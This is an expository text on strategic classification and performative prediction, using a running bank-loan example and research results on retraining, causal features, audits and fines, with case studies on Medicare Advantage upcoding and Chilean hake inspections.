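The speed of retraining affects who moves first in the game. A bank that keeps its threshold fixed while applicants adapt is the leader, as in the earlier sections. A bank that refits faster than applicants adapt becomes the follower, because applicants can learn how it reacts and plan for that. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic et al., 2021) shows that a decision-maker can bring about either order by choosing how often to update.

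They also give examples from ordinary learning problems in which both sides do better when the subjects lead. In a zero-sum game, a decision-maker never does worse by following than by leading, because the follower sees the other side's choice before making its own. Strategic classification usually isn't zero-sum, so this is not a general reason to retrain quickly. The bank in the loan example has nothing to gain by following, since it can lead with a threshold of 70 and make no errors.

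### Searching for the optimal rule

When a decision-maker changes its rule slightly, its performative risk changes because the new rule classifies the existing data differently and because subjects respond differently. Retraining accounts only for the first effect. At a threshold of 65, raising the threshold looks harmful on the first effect alone but is worthwhile once the subjects' response is included. A search for the optimum therefore has to estimate that response, either by trying out rules or by modelling it.

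The bank could find the best threshold, 70, by trial. It would make four bad loans at 66, three at 67, two at 68, one at 69 and none at 70. To learn that 71 was too high, it would have to find out that the applicant it now refused, who started at 60, would have repaid. This search is easy because there is only one threshold to set and the errors fall steadily as it approaches 70. With many weights, the performative risk can have several low points even if the ordinary loss has only one, and a search by small steps can end at a point that isn't the lowest.

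A broader search doesn't have to deploy every rule. After each deployment, the decision-maker can calculate how any other rule would have done on the same data, and ε limits how much the subjects' response could change that result. Suppose the current rule has an average loss of 0.20 and another would have had 0.30 on the same data. If the subjects' response could change the other rule's loss by at most 0.04, its loss in use would be at least 0.26, still above 0.20, so the decision-maker can discard it without deploying it.

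Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method that uses such limits to decide which rule to try next. Its guarantee weakens quickly as rules become more complex. If d measures the complexity of the search, which is at most the number of weights, the guaranteed bound on average excess loss after T deployments shrinks roughly as T to the power −1/(d + 2). Halving this bound takes eight times as many deployments when d is 1, and 4,096 times as many when d is 10. Each trial also harms people who are refused loans, or get loans they can't repay, under rules the bank later abandons.

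Modelling the response requires fewer deployments than trial and error. The decision-maker deploys a varied set of rules, fits a model of how the data change in response, and then computes the best rule under that model. The Kenyan experiment worked this way, with random rewards in place of varied rules. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite a result by Lin and Zrnic that the excess loss has two parts: one from limited data, which shrinks roughly as 1/√n for n observations, and one from using the wrong kind of model, which doesn't shrink with more data. A rough model can therefore beat trial and error when data are scarce, but with enough data its errors limit how good the rule can be.

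*PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) compares ordinary training with training that accounts for the shift in the data, using credit records among other data sets. The two did about equally well when the shift was small, and ordinary training fell behind as the shift grew. The shifts were simulated, as they are in nearly all experiments in this field. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no data set that records how a real population responded to a range of deployed models. They also argue that plain retraining seems practical only when samples are easy to get, which in effect requires a good simulation. But a decision-maker with a good simulation could use it to look for the optimal rule directly.

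### When accurate predictions are a poor goal

An older question is whether a published prediction can be right if it changes what it predicts. Morgenstern thought it generally couldn't. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, showed that at least one possible prediction will come true if the outcome depends continuously on the prediction. On a graph of outcomes against predictions, both running from 0 to 1, an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right must meet the diagonal, where the prediction equals the outcome.

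They didn't explain how to find that prediction, and real decisions often break the continuity condition. For example, a school may give extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cut-off, so a tiny change in the prediction can make a large difference. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is still possible and can be efficient. Accurate here means calibrated, so that outcomes match predictions on average, even within many chosen groups of people. The method runs an algorithm for n rounds that stays calibrated even against an opponent who picks each outcome after seeing the prediction. This produces n prediction rules, and the method picks one at random for each new prediction. The calibration error falls roughly as 1/√n.

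The theorem assumes that predictions change outcomes but leave features alone, as when a risk score leads a school to help a pupil. It does not cover applicants who game the rule by inflating their scores, because they change their features without changing the outcome being predicted.

Perdomo then shows that a calibrated prediction can be the worst one available. In his example, all cases look alike, and the outcome either happens or doesn't. If the published probability p is at most 0.5, the outcome happens with probability p + 0.01, and if p is higher, with probability p − 0.01. No single prediction is exactly right. But a forecaster who alternates at random between 0.5 and a number just above it is right on average, and no reasonable test of calibration will find a noticeable fault. The average squared error is about 0.25, the highest any prediction can produce here. Predicting 0 or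 1 every time gives an error of only 0.01, because the outcome then matches the prediction 99% of the time.

Low error isn't a sufficient goal. If a school's predictions affect whether its pupils graduate, it could be that 1% graduate when the school predicts 0 (not graduating) and 99% graduate when it predicts 1 (graduating). Both predictions have the same error, so a school that judged its model by accuracy alone would have no reason to prefer the second. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing error by changing outcomes "steering", as opposed to "learning". A decision-maker that can steer people has to decide separately which outcomes it wants.

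### Signs that retraining is chasing its subjects

The most useful warning is a gap between the errors expected from a refitted rule and the errors it actually makes. When the bank moved from 60 to 61, it expected one error from its data and got nine. At 62 it expected two and got eight, and at 63 it expected three and got seven. Ordinary sampling noise would make some new rules do better than expected and others worse. If each change looks like an improvement but repeatedly produces more errors than expected, that suggests subjects are responding to the changes. A decision-maker can check for this only if it records the expected error of every new rule before using it.

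A cluster that follows the threshold is another clue. Under retraining, the bank's eleven applicants at the threshold moved from 60 to 61 to 62, always one step behind the bank. Thresholds or weights that keep moving in the same direction are also a clue. So are those that return to old values after several rounds, like the bank's threshold when a tenth of applicants never respond.

The data may also change for reasons unrelated to the rule. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, distinguish these external changes from changes the model causes, and note that both can occur in the same system. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) combines the two in a credit-scoring simulation. A bank with several branches can tell them apart by introducing a new threshold in some branches before others. A recession would affect applicants everywhere, but a cluster that moves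 with the threshold should appear first in the branches that changed it, unless applicants can choose their branch.

Even when retraining no longer changes the rule, the rule may still have a problem. At a cutoff of 65, the bank expected five errors and got five, so the gap between expected and actual errors disappeared, but the bad loans continued. The bank could check whether 66 works better by using it for one round and counting the defaults.

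## Choosing features that are hard to game

The defences described so far adjust the bank's threshold or the weights in its score. The bank could also change the features that go into the score.

Now suppose the score rises only when applicants do something that makes them more likely to repay, such as paying off old debts. Anyone who climbs to 60 then becomes as reliable as an applicant who started there, so the original threshold of 60 produces no errors. Applicants who start from 50 to 59 raise their scores, get loans and repay them, so the bank makes 51 good loans instead of 41. A threshold of 70 also produces no errors, but the bank makes only 41 loans. Applicants spend 55 in total under either threshold, but at 70 the spending comes from ten people who would have repaid anyway.

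Most real scores lie in between. Suppose a share r of the ten applicants who climb to 60 improve and repay, and the others default. If a default loses the bank five times what a repaid loan earns, the lower threshold is more profitable only when r is above 5/6. To choose between 60 and 70, the bank therefore needs to know how raising the score affects repayment.

A feature is causal if changing it changes the outcome. A proxy feature is correlated with the outcome but doesn't cause it, as with books in the home and success at school. Building rules from causal features alone, so that subjects can raise their scores only by improving, is often a good remedy for gaming, but it is hard to do and sometimes the wrong choice.

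### Why records can't identify the causes

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, by Miller, Milli and Hardt, gives the example of a software company whose best engineers contribute more to open-source projects. The company's records could look the same whether contributing makes people better engineers or skill leads people to contribute and they learn nothing from it. If the company rewards contributions, its applicants will become more skilled only if contributing improves their skill. Otherwise they will just contribute more.

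Miller and colleagues measure the improvement that a rule f induces as

I(f) = average outcome after subjects respond − average outcome before.

When the bank's points are real, I is 10/101 at a threshold of 60 and zero at 70.

"Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise" proves that anyone who could always find a decision rule that leads applicants to improve could also work out which way causation runs. Take two variables with a direct causal link, such as contributions and skill, and look for a rule that raises skill when applicants can change only their contributions. If contributions cause skill, such a rule exists. If skill causes contributions, no rule will work, because changing contributions doesn't affect skill. Repeating this for each linked pair gives the direction of every link. Records alone generally aren't enough to determine those directions, so a method that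 uses only records can't reliably design rules that lead applicants to improve.

The proof assumes that no hidden factor drives both variables and that changing a cause can always improve its effect on average. The task is still possible, because an experiment can reveal what records can't. Intuition is less reliable. For example, rewarding employees for punctuality sounds like it would make them more productive, but Miller and colleagues cite evidence that it doesn't.

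A correct list of causes isn't enough to decide which features to reward, because rewarding a feature that doesn't cause the outcome can still improve it. An exam mark doesn't cause knowledge, but students will learn more if their school rewards marks and studying is the easiest way to raise them. Miller and colleagues model this with a cause X, an outcome Y and a proxy Z, and a rule that scores people on Z alone. In one version of their model, raising Z by 1 takes 0.625 units of effort if X stays the same, but only 0.5 if X also rises by 0.5. People who want a higher score then raise both, so the outcome improves even though the rule doesn't use X.

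### Rewarding the right kind of effort

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, consider the actions that produce the features. In their main example, a student divides a fixed amount of time between studying, cheating on a test and copying homework. An hour of studying adds 2 marks to the test and 2 to the homework. An hour of cheating adds 3 marks to the test only, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework only. For either piece of work alone, the dishonest option adds more marks per hour than studying.

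Suppose marks simply add up, and the final grade gives the test a weight of w and the homework a weight of 1 − w. An hour then adds to the grade:

- 2 if the student studies
- 3w if the student cheats
- 3(1 − w) if the student copies

Studying is the best use of a student's time whenever the test's weight in the grade, w, is between 1/3 and 2/3. Students would therefore study if the test counted for half the grade, but cheat if it were the whole grade.

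If an hour of cheating or copying added 5 marks, no choice of weights would get the student to study. The student could replace an hour of studying with 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying, get the same marks and have 12 minutes left over. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if some mix of other actions produces features at least as high with less effort, no rule that rewards higher features can induce the desired action. They also prove that if no such mix exists, a weighted sum of the features can induce it.

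A designer can look for features that all improve with honest effort but that subjects have to fake separately. Kleinberg and Raghavan suggest that a review site could rank restaurants by both ratings and number of visitors. A restaurant can pay people to write reviews or to check in at the door, but better food raises both figures.

Some features discourage behaviour that helps people. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's concern about a child-welfare risk tool that counts a family's use of food stamps and public housing. Families who fear a high risk score might avoid both.

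The height of a threshold also affects whether subjects game the system or improve, since gaming is most common just below the threshold. In Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's model, a firm that anticipates this sets a stricter threshold, which leaves unqualified subjects far enough below it that improving is their better option. Some qualified subjects still game their way in, but the firm wants to accept them anyway.

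Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the designer knows every action the subject can take and how much each action adds to each feature. Few institutions know this. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the approach to accept-or-reject decisions and to subjects who may not understand the rule or the causal links between features.

### Learning what to reward by changing the rule

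A decision-maker that can't tell from its records what to reward can try different rules and compare the outcomes. Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020), in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, do this for rules that add up weighted features:

1. Publish a rule that rewards nothing, and record the average outcome.
2. For each of the d features, publish a rule that rewards only that feature, and record how much the average outcome changes.
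3. Weight each feature in proportion to the change it produced.

This takes d + 1 rounds. The decision-maker can also run the trials at the same time by giving different groups different rules. It doesn't need to know what people did to raise their features, or even how many relevant features it can't observe. If outcomes are linear and the disutility of effort is quadratic, the resulting weights produce an average outcome as close as desired to the best that weights of a fixed overall size can achieve.

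Shavit and colleagues illustrate the problem with a car insurer that knows whether customers own a car, drive a minivan or have a motorcycle licence, but not how carefully they drive. The table uses their numbers to show what happens if the insurer rewards each feature with a weight of 1.

| Feature rewarded | Does it make customers safer in itself? | Change in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Owning a car | No | +2 |
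| Driving a minivan | No | 0 |
| Having a motorcycle licence | Yes | −1 |

In this example, people who buy a car start driving more carefully to protect it. Learning to ride a motorcycle helps people anticipate what riders will do, which improves their safety by 1 unit, but it also makes them more reckless, which reduces their safety by 2. If the insurer rewarded only the ability to anticipate riders, the one cause it can observe, its customers would have more accidents.

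Minivan drivers are already careful, often because they have children, so minivan ownership helps the insurer predict the costs of customers who don't respond to the rule. It misleads the insurer about anyone who buys a minivan for the discount. Shavit and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the prediction error equals the error on the original population plus the error in predicting how much people's responses change their outcomes. The insurer should rely less on minivan ownership as more customers respond to the rule.

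The trials temporarily make decisions less accurate, and the decision-maker has to wait for the outcomes. Shavit and colleagues therefore recommend the method where outcomes arrive quickly, as when predicting short-term creditworthiness but not long-term success at work. The method also needs outcomes for everyone, including refused applicants. *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (2021) uses changes in the decision rule to estimate the causal effects of features on outcomes when hidden differences between people influence both.

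### When a causal rule makes no errors

A bank that knows some of the causes of repayment may still be unable to observe others. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, study this case with a causal graph that has three arrows:

- from the causal features to the outcome
- from a hidden factor U to the outcome
- from U to the proxy features

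In one loan example, income affects repayment. Education is only correlated with repayment, because both depend on socioeconomic status, which the bank can't see. Socioeconomic status is called a confounder because it makes education appear to affect repayment.

Suppose, in the bank example, that points are real and that some applicants have relatives who would help with the payments. Those applicants repay if they score at least 50, and everyone else repays only if they score at least 60. Góis and colleagues would call the scores from 50 to 59 the ambiguous region, because whether an applicant there repays depends on the hidden factor. A bank that expected nobody to respond might use education to guess which of these applicants have relatives who would help.

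With a threshold of 60, the bank doesn't have to guess who in the ambiguous region will repay, because everyone there climbs to 60, where they all repay with or without help. If the loan were worth 20 instead of 10, applicants who start from 40 to 49 would also climb to 60 and repay. But if it were worth only 5, applicants from 50 to 54 wouldn't climb, and the bank would wrongly refuse those with relatives to help.

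Góis and colleagues prove a general version. The max-gap is the furthest that anyone in the ambiguous region has to move to reach its upper edge, where the outcome is good whatever the value of U. If subjects are willing to move at least the max-gap, a rule that uses only causal features and accepts people from that edge upwards makes no errors after they respond, however much further they are willing to move. The bank therefore needs to know only that applicants are willing to move at least ten points, whereas it had to know exactly how far they would move when points were worthless.

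The theorem requires that the causal features and U together fully determine the outcome, and that a change that helps one subject never harms another. It also measures the effort of a change by the distance moved. Its condition on how far subjects will move is stricter than some cases need. In one of Góis and colleagues' examples, the max-gap is 0.5, but no linear rule that also uses the proxy does better than the causal rule once subjects are willing to move 1/3. At 1/3, the causal rule still wrongly refuses about 4% of people, and these errors disappear at 0.5.

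### The trade-off when outcomes are uncertain

Two people with the same income and background may not both repay, so the bank usually can't move everyone to a point where repayment is certain. For such cases, Góis and colleagues consider rules that a decision-maker trains before anyone responds, and divide the loss after the response into three parts:

loss = incomplete information + transfer error + chance.

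Error from incomplete information arises because U is not available to the rule. Transfer error arises when the relation between features and outcome changes after training. Error from chance would remain even if U were known.

A causal rule has no transfer error, because income affects repayment in the same way after people change their incomes. It loses the information that the proxies provide about U, but this loss can't exceed the entropy of U, which measures how uncertain U is. If U has only two possible values, its entropy is at most 1 bit. A rule that uses proxies loses less information, but its transfer error has no upper limit.

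That contrast arises partly because Góis and colleagues measure loss with cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident wrong predictions. Suppose a lender accepts anyone with at least a 99% predicted chance of repaying, and applicants change their proxies until they reach exactly 99%. Each one who defaults adds 4.6 to the loss, compared with 0.7 if the cut-off were 50%, and the penalty grows without limit as the cut-off approaches 100%. A bank that counts bad loans instead faces a limited, though possibly large, risk from proxies, because the share of wrong decisions can't exceed 100%.

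Góis and colleagues tested their theory on simulated people with one causal feature, one proxy and one hidden factor. For each level of effort that people would put into changing their features, the researchers searched for the linear rule that made the fewest errors after people responded to it. As effort rose, the best rule gave the proxy less weight, and eventually none. When people put in more effort than the training had assumed, rules that used the proxy made more errors, while causal rules remained optimal.

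In another simulation, they trained rules before anyone responded and varied how hard each feature was to change. When the proxy was much easier to change than the causal feature, the rule that used it did far worse than the causal rule. When the proxy was much harder to change, using it was slightly better, because people mostly left it alone and it remained informative about U. This favours causal rules when the designer doesn't know how hard each feature is to change, since the possible loss from using a proxy was much larger than the possible gain.

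They found the same patterns using real incomes and ages from a public credit data set, with income as the cause and age as the proxy, but they had to generate the hidden factor and the repayments themselves. Age is an odd choice, since applicants can lie about it but can't change it. The experiment shows that the theory works with realistic incomes and ages if its causal graph is right, but not that a bank could find the right graph. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023), which trains rules for settings where changing features can change outcomes, acknowledges that the field "remains far from being applicable in real social settings".

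### Causal features on real data

If causal relations stay the same when other things change, rules that use only causes should also work better in new places and populations. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, tested this on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each data set covered several domains, so they could train a model in one and test it in another. They selected the features that causally influence the outcome, then compared models trained on only those features with models trained on all of them.

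The models that used all the features were more accurate than the causal models in every task, both in the original domain and in the new one. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy when moved to the new domain. Special methods for causal learning did no better than ordinary training on the causal features. Algorithms for discovering causes from data either failed to run or selected features that predicted no better than the hand-picked ones. The results held when Nastl and Hardt allowed for mistakes in classifying the features.

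*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) disputes what Nastl and Hardt's results imply about causality. Several features they had classed as causal had a different relation to the outcome in different domains, so the assumption behind causal models had failed. Some non-causal features stayed stable, which helped the models that used all the features. This defends the theory but doesn't help a designer much, because experts choosing causal features for a real system could make the same mistakes.

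*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why ordinary training so often does better on realistic data. The available data usually can't identify which features have a stable relation to the outcome, and even when they can, those features may predict the outcome poorly. For example, a symptom of skin cancer doesn't cause the disease, but a model that ignored symptoms would discard some of the best evidence.

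Nastl and Hardt compared existing populations, where nobody had a reason to change a feature because a model rewarded it, so their results don't show that proxies are safe when people game a rule. A proxy may stay stable from one region to the next and still fail once lenders use it to decide who gets a loan.

Dropping proxies reduces accuracy, and people who try to list the causes of an outcome often get them wrong. A proxy can also be hard to game without being a cause, as some of the phone habits in the Kenyan experiment were.

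### Sorting the candidate features

A designer can combine these results by asking three things about each feature: how cheaply subjects can fake it, whether raising it changes the outcome, and how much it helps prediction. The answers depend on what people do to raise the feature, so the designer should start with their actions:

1. List the ways a subject could raise the feature, including dishonest ones. A credit score might rise because someone paid off a debt, opened an unneeded account or forged a document.
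2. Estimate what each action costs, preferably from an experiment or existing traces of gaming. If subjects can cheaply falsify the record of a causal feature, treat it as cheap to fake until there is a way to check it.
3. Find out which actions change the outcome, by trying rules on different groups where possible. Treat a feature as a proxy until there is evidence that raising it helps.
4. Measure how much accuracy falls when the rule leaves the feature out, using records from before subjects knew about the rule. A feature that predicts well alone may add little to the others.

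The table suggests what to do with each feature, based on the action that subjects are most likely to take to raise it.

| Effect of that action | Feature adds much accuracy | Feature adds little accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Improves the outcome | Use it | Use it if the improvement is worth encouraging |
| No effect, and the action is expensive | Use it, with less weight if some people can fake it more easily than others | Drop it |
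| No effect, and the action is cheap | Drop it, or use it only with checks | Drop it |
| Makes the outcome worse | Don't reward it | Don't reward it |
| Subjects can't change the feature | Use it if the law allows | Drop it |

Subjects can game features they can't change only by falsifying them, but such features give a rejected subject no way to qualify. For instance, a chronic illness may make a borrower less able to repay, and the borrower can do nothing about it. A rule built only from such features would be accurate, but it would not produce the ten extra good borrowers that the bank gained at 60.

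After sorting the features one by one, the designer should look at them together. Two features that are each fairly easy to fake may work well as a pair if honest effort raises both, as with the test and the homework.

A designer who is unsure which features to use can prepare a few candidate rules, such as one that uses only the likely causes and another that adds the proxies that are hard to fake, and compare them on new cases. Kostin and colleagues show that, for linear prediction, the number of new cases needed to pick the best candidate grows in proportion to log(M)/Δ, where M is the number of candidates and Δ is the gap in error between the best candidate and the rest. Large shifts in the population tend to widen this gap, so causal knowledge is most useful when the population has changed a lot. The result assumes that the new population is the same whichever rule the designer picks.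 A bank whose applicants respond to the rule would have to use each candidate in different branches and wait to see which borrowers repay.

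## Verifying claims with audits and penalties

Income is a causal feature because it helps borrowers repay, but an applicant can forge a payslip without earning more. A bank that relies on reported income therefore has to check some of the reports. It doesn't have to catch every forger, as long as the risk of getting caught is high enough to make forgery not worthwhile.

Suppose applicants in the loan example can falsify their scores, again at a cost of 1 per point. With the threshold at 60, the applicant at 59 gains 9 by faking one point, since the loan is worth 10. If the bank audits one application in ten, the fine has to exceed 90 to outweigh that gain. This ignores the loan itself, which an applicant who gets caught would normally lose too. With an audit probability of p and a fine of F, faking one point is worth

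10(1 − p) − 1 − pF = 9 − p(10 + F).

When p is 0.1, a fine above 80 is enough. The applicant at 55 gains only 5 by lying, so a fine above 40 would deter them. The bank must set its fine for the people just below the threshold, who have the most to gain.

If the fine deters everyone, the bank can keep its threshold at 60 and make 41 good loans, and nobody has to obtain extra points, as applicants did when the threshold was 70. But audits catch only false claims. An applicant who raised a score by opening unneeded credit accounts would pass the audit, because the accounts exist.

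### Audits as a price on each feature

A lender can check some features more often than others. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, treat each audit rate as a price added to the cost of faking that feature:

price of faking = cost of faking + p × Δ.

Here p is the chance of detection for that feature, and Δ is the difference in value between getting accepted and getting caught. In the paper's example, getting accepted is worth 1 and getting caught is worth −1, so Δ is 2. The table shows how much a rejected applicant would give up for each way of qualifying.

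| Way to qualify | No audits | 5% detection | 40% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn a credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Really raise income | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Inflate reported income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Overstate assets | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

At a 5% detection rate the applicant overstates assets, and at 40% they earn the credential instead. Whether people game a rule or improve can therefore depend on how well the institution checks their claims, even if the rule and all other costs stay the same. The lender doesn't need to reach 40%, because detecting 20% of false asset claims and 15% of false income claims would already make both kinds of lie cost as much as the credential. Checking assets alone wouldn't help, because the applicant would inflate income instead.

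A lender that can check a feature may be able to keep using it in its decision rule even if the feature is easy to fake. Finding the best audit rates is manageable when the lender has only a few features to check. It becomes NP-hard when applicants can choose among overlapping sets of features to fake and the lender has a fixed limit on inspections.

### Whom to audit on a limited budget

Agencies that house homeless people often combine government records with what applicants report about themselves, such as past drug use. Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, ask which reports such an agency should check. They assume that lying costs nothing unless the agency finds out. If help is worth 1 to an applicant, and a liar who gets caught loses it and pays a fine c, honesty pays when

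(1 + c) × audit probability ≥ 1.

With no audits at all, a fixed rule can keep people honest only by ignoring everything they report about themselves.

When everyone above a threshold gets help, the agency's best policy is to always audit reports that must be false and never audit reports that must be true, for instance because the applicant's official records would be enough to qualify. The agency then spreads its remaining audits evenly, at random, over all the other reports that qualify. This works better than concentrating on the most surprising claims, because liars can claim anything and would choose whichever claim the agency checked least.

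Better records can reduce the fine needed to deter false reports. Suppose 40 of the bank's applicants report qualifying scores, and the bank can afford four audits. Each report has a 10% chance of an audit, so the fine must be at least 90, nine times the loan's value of 10. If tax records confirm 20 of the reports, the bank can use its four audits on the other 20. Each of those then has a 20% chance of an audit, and a fine of 40 is enough.

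This guarantee applies when one applicant considers lying while everyone else is honest. If 40 more applicants lied at the same time, the four audits would cover only 5% of the reports, and a fine of 90 would no longer deter anyone. A bank can avoid this problem by committing to audit a fixed share of reports instead of a fixed number, but it then has to pay for more audits in years with more reports.

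Choosing whom to audit is harder when an agency has only k places to give to the highest scorers. Finding the best audit policy is then NP-hard even with four applicants, because a place taken from a caught liar goes to someone else. Auditing the winners at random is a reasonable substitute. With B audits, applicants gain nothing on average by lying if (1 + c)B/k is at least 1, where c is the penalty for a caught lie relative to the value of a place.

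### Diagnoses in Medicare Advantage

The largest real test of these ideas involves private insurers in Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. About 35 million Medicare members belong to private Medicare Advantage plans. Medicare pays these plans more for sicker members, using a risk score built from the diagnoses the plans submit. In traditional Medicare, which pays doctors and hospitals directly, diagnoses don't affect most payments.

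Comparing the scores of people in private plans and traditional Medicare would be misleading, because healthier or sicker people may prefer private plans. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, instead looked at how the average score of all older people in a market changed as private plans gained market share. Switching plans doesn't change anyone's health, so the average should stay the same if both systems record diagnoses alike. If private plans gave the same person a score 10% higher, the average would rise by about 1% whenever another tenth of the market joined them. Scores did rise with the private share, and they estimated that private plan members' scores were 6% to 16% higher than they would have been in traditional Medicare. The gap was wider where insurers and doctors had closer business ties.

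MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), the annual report of a commission that advises Congress, has the latest estimate. It estimates that people in private plans had scores about 14% higher than similar people in traditional Medicare in 2024, and projects a gap of about 10% for 2026. A standard cut of 5.9%, the smallest the law allows, reduces the 2026 gap to about 4%, which still costs Medicare $22 billion. Insurers reject the estimate. Buck's *MedPAC* (2026), a memo from a group that lobbies for the plans, cites an analysis by leaders of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, that puts the difference at only 1.5% to 2%.

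Some of the extra diagnoses have no support in the patient's medical records. Federal auditors found almost $180 million in overpayments over two years at just two plans (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*). Other extra diagnoses are real conditions that a doctor in traditional Medicare wouldn't have bothered to record. Both kinds raise payments, and MedPAC can't fully separate them. An audit compares diagnoses with medical records, so it can catch only the unsupported ones.

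Audits that only recover the money are also a weak deterrent. In Estornell and colleagues' formula, an insurer that only has to return what it gained faces a fine of zero, so misreporting pays unless an audit is certain. For years CMS audited only a small sample of contracts. Mondaq reports that in 2025 CMS announced it would audit every contract every year.

The amount recovered depends heavily on extrapolation, which Milliman describes as auditing a small sample of a plan's members and using the errors to calculate the overpayment for all of them. Suppose auditors check 200 of a plan's 10,000 members and find overpayments of $100,000. The insurer would owe $5 million with extrapolation, but only $100,000 without it. A 2023 rule allowed extrapolation, but a federal judge in Texas struck down the rule in September 2025, according to the law firm Mintz (2025), and the government appealed.

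WilmerHale's *Decision Vacating CMS Rule Governing RADV Audits Has Important Implications* (2025) describes a serious objection insurers have to these audits. CMS calculated its payment for each diagnosis from unaudited traditional Medicare claims. Suppose a disease adds $5,000 to a patient's costs, but only 80 of every 100 people with that diagnosis on their claims really have it. The formula pays $4,000 per diagnosis, or $400,000 for all 100, which equals the added costs of the 80 real patients. If an audit takes back the payments for the other 20, an insurer with the same error rate gets only $320,000. CMS accepted this argument in 2012 and promised an adjustment, but the 2023 rule left it out.

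All this has made enforcement slow. AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Releases Update on Medicare Advantage RADV Audit Plans* put overpayments for unsupported diagnoses at about $17 billion a year, when CMS had not yet collected on its audits of payments from 2011 to 2013. In November 2026 CMS proposed new audit rules, which it expects will recover about $9 billion for each year of payments. EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026) notes that this figure is an estimate and that the public can comment until January 2027.

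Changing the formula has had a clearer effect. In 2015 Geruso recommended giving less weight to the conditions that are easiest to manipulate (UT Austin, 2015). The strategy-robust rule in Kenya worked the same way. Between 2024 and 2026 CMS phased in a formula designed to reduce the effect of coding differences. MedPAC estimates that it narrowed the gap by 2.9 percentage points in each of the three years. Unlike an audit, a new formula applies to every plan at once and doesn't require anyone to prove that a diagnosis is false.

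The standard 5.9% cut is cruder because insurers differ so much in how much extra coding they do. In 2024, 16% of members were in plans whose extra coding was smaller than the cut, while eight insurers had scores more than 20% above traditional Medicare's. A uniform cut underpays some plans that do little extra coding and still overpays those that do the most.

### Inspections that vendors learned to predict

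Subjects may also learn when auditors come and where they look. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) studied this in Chile, which bans the sale of hake every September while the fish breed. The vendors faced a choice like that of the bank's applicants, though they had no score to game. They could make money by selling hake illegally, but they risked losing the fish and paying a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

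The experiment covered 106 groups of vendors, most of which moved between several street markets during the week. In September 2015 the national fisheries agency inspected 83 of the groups, chosen at random. The researchers varied the number of visits and whether they followed a fixed schedule or fell on days that changed from week to week. To measure the results, they sent people posing as shoppers to try to buy hake, even from stalls that had none on display.

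| Type of inspection | Change in the share of stalls selling hake, relative to the control group |
|---|---|
| Predictable | −6 points |
| Unpredictable | −19 points |
| More than once a week | −7 points |
| Once a week | −16 points |

The drop under predictable inspections could easily be due to chance, but the difference between predictable and unpredictable ones probably isn't (p = 0.036). The difference between frequent and weekly visits is less certain (p = 0.28). About half of the inspected groups also worked in areas with a publicity campaign against buying hake, which may have caused part of the drops.

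Vendors learned from a fixed inspection schedule where it was safe to sell. They sold more hake at the markets and on the weekdays where they hadn't met an inspector, although this evidence is weaker because the agency chose which markets to visit. A bank would have the same problem if it audited 10% of its applications but always picked those that arrived on a Monday.

Vendors also found ways to pass inspections. Some hid the hake in a cooler behind the stall. Others put it on ice and said they had frozen it in August, before the ban, and inspectors were more lenient with them. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas used one of these tricks. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak argue that with every visit, vendors expect more visits but also learn what inspectors overlook, which could explain why frequent visits worked no better than less frequent ones.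 In their simulations, frequent inspections work better in the long run, once vendors have no more loopholes to learn.

These tricks also made the inspections look more effective than they were. Open sales of fresh hake fell by about 18 points, but sales of any hake, including hidden and "frozen" fish, fell by only 13, a drop that could be due to chance. An agency that relied on what its inspectors saw would have missed the difference. The publicity campaign alone reduced sales by about 13 points without leading vendors to hide or freeze their fish. The Chilean government later expanded the campaign.

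### Harsh fines and false accusations

Only the product of the audit rate and the penalty matters to a liar, so a bank could save money by auditing almost nobody and threatening an enormous fine. The table shows the audit rate at which lying is no longer worthwhile for the applicant at 59. The figures are based on an assumed 2% chance that an audit wrongly accuses an honest applicant, who then loses the loan and pays the fine.

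| Fine | Audit rate needed | False accusations per 1,000 honest applicants | Loss to each person accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 18 | 10 |
| 20 | 30% | 6 | 30 |
| 80 | 10% | 2 | 90 |
| 890 | 1% | 0.2 | 900 |

The total loss to honest applicants is 180 in every row, but the harshest fine concentrates it on very few people. Losing 900 over a loan worth 10 could ruin someone, while 90 people could probably each bear a loss of 10. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that a firm prefers severe penalties and little checking if it doesn't bear the harm of false accusations, while a planner who counts that harm prefers lighter penalties and more checking.

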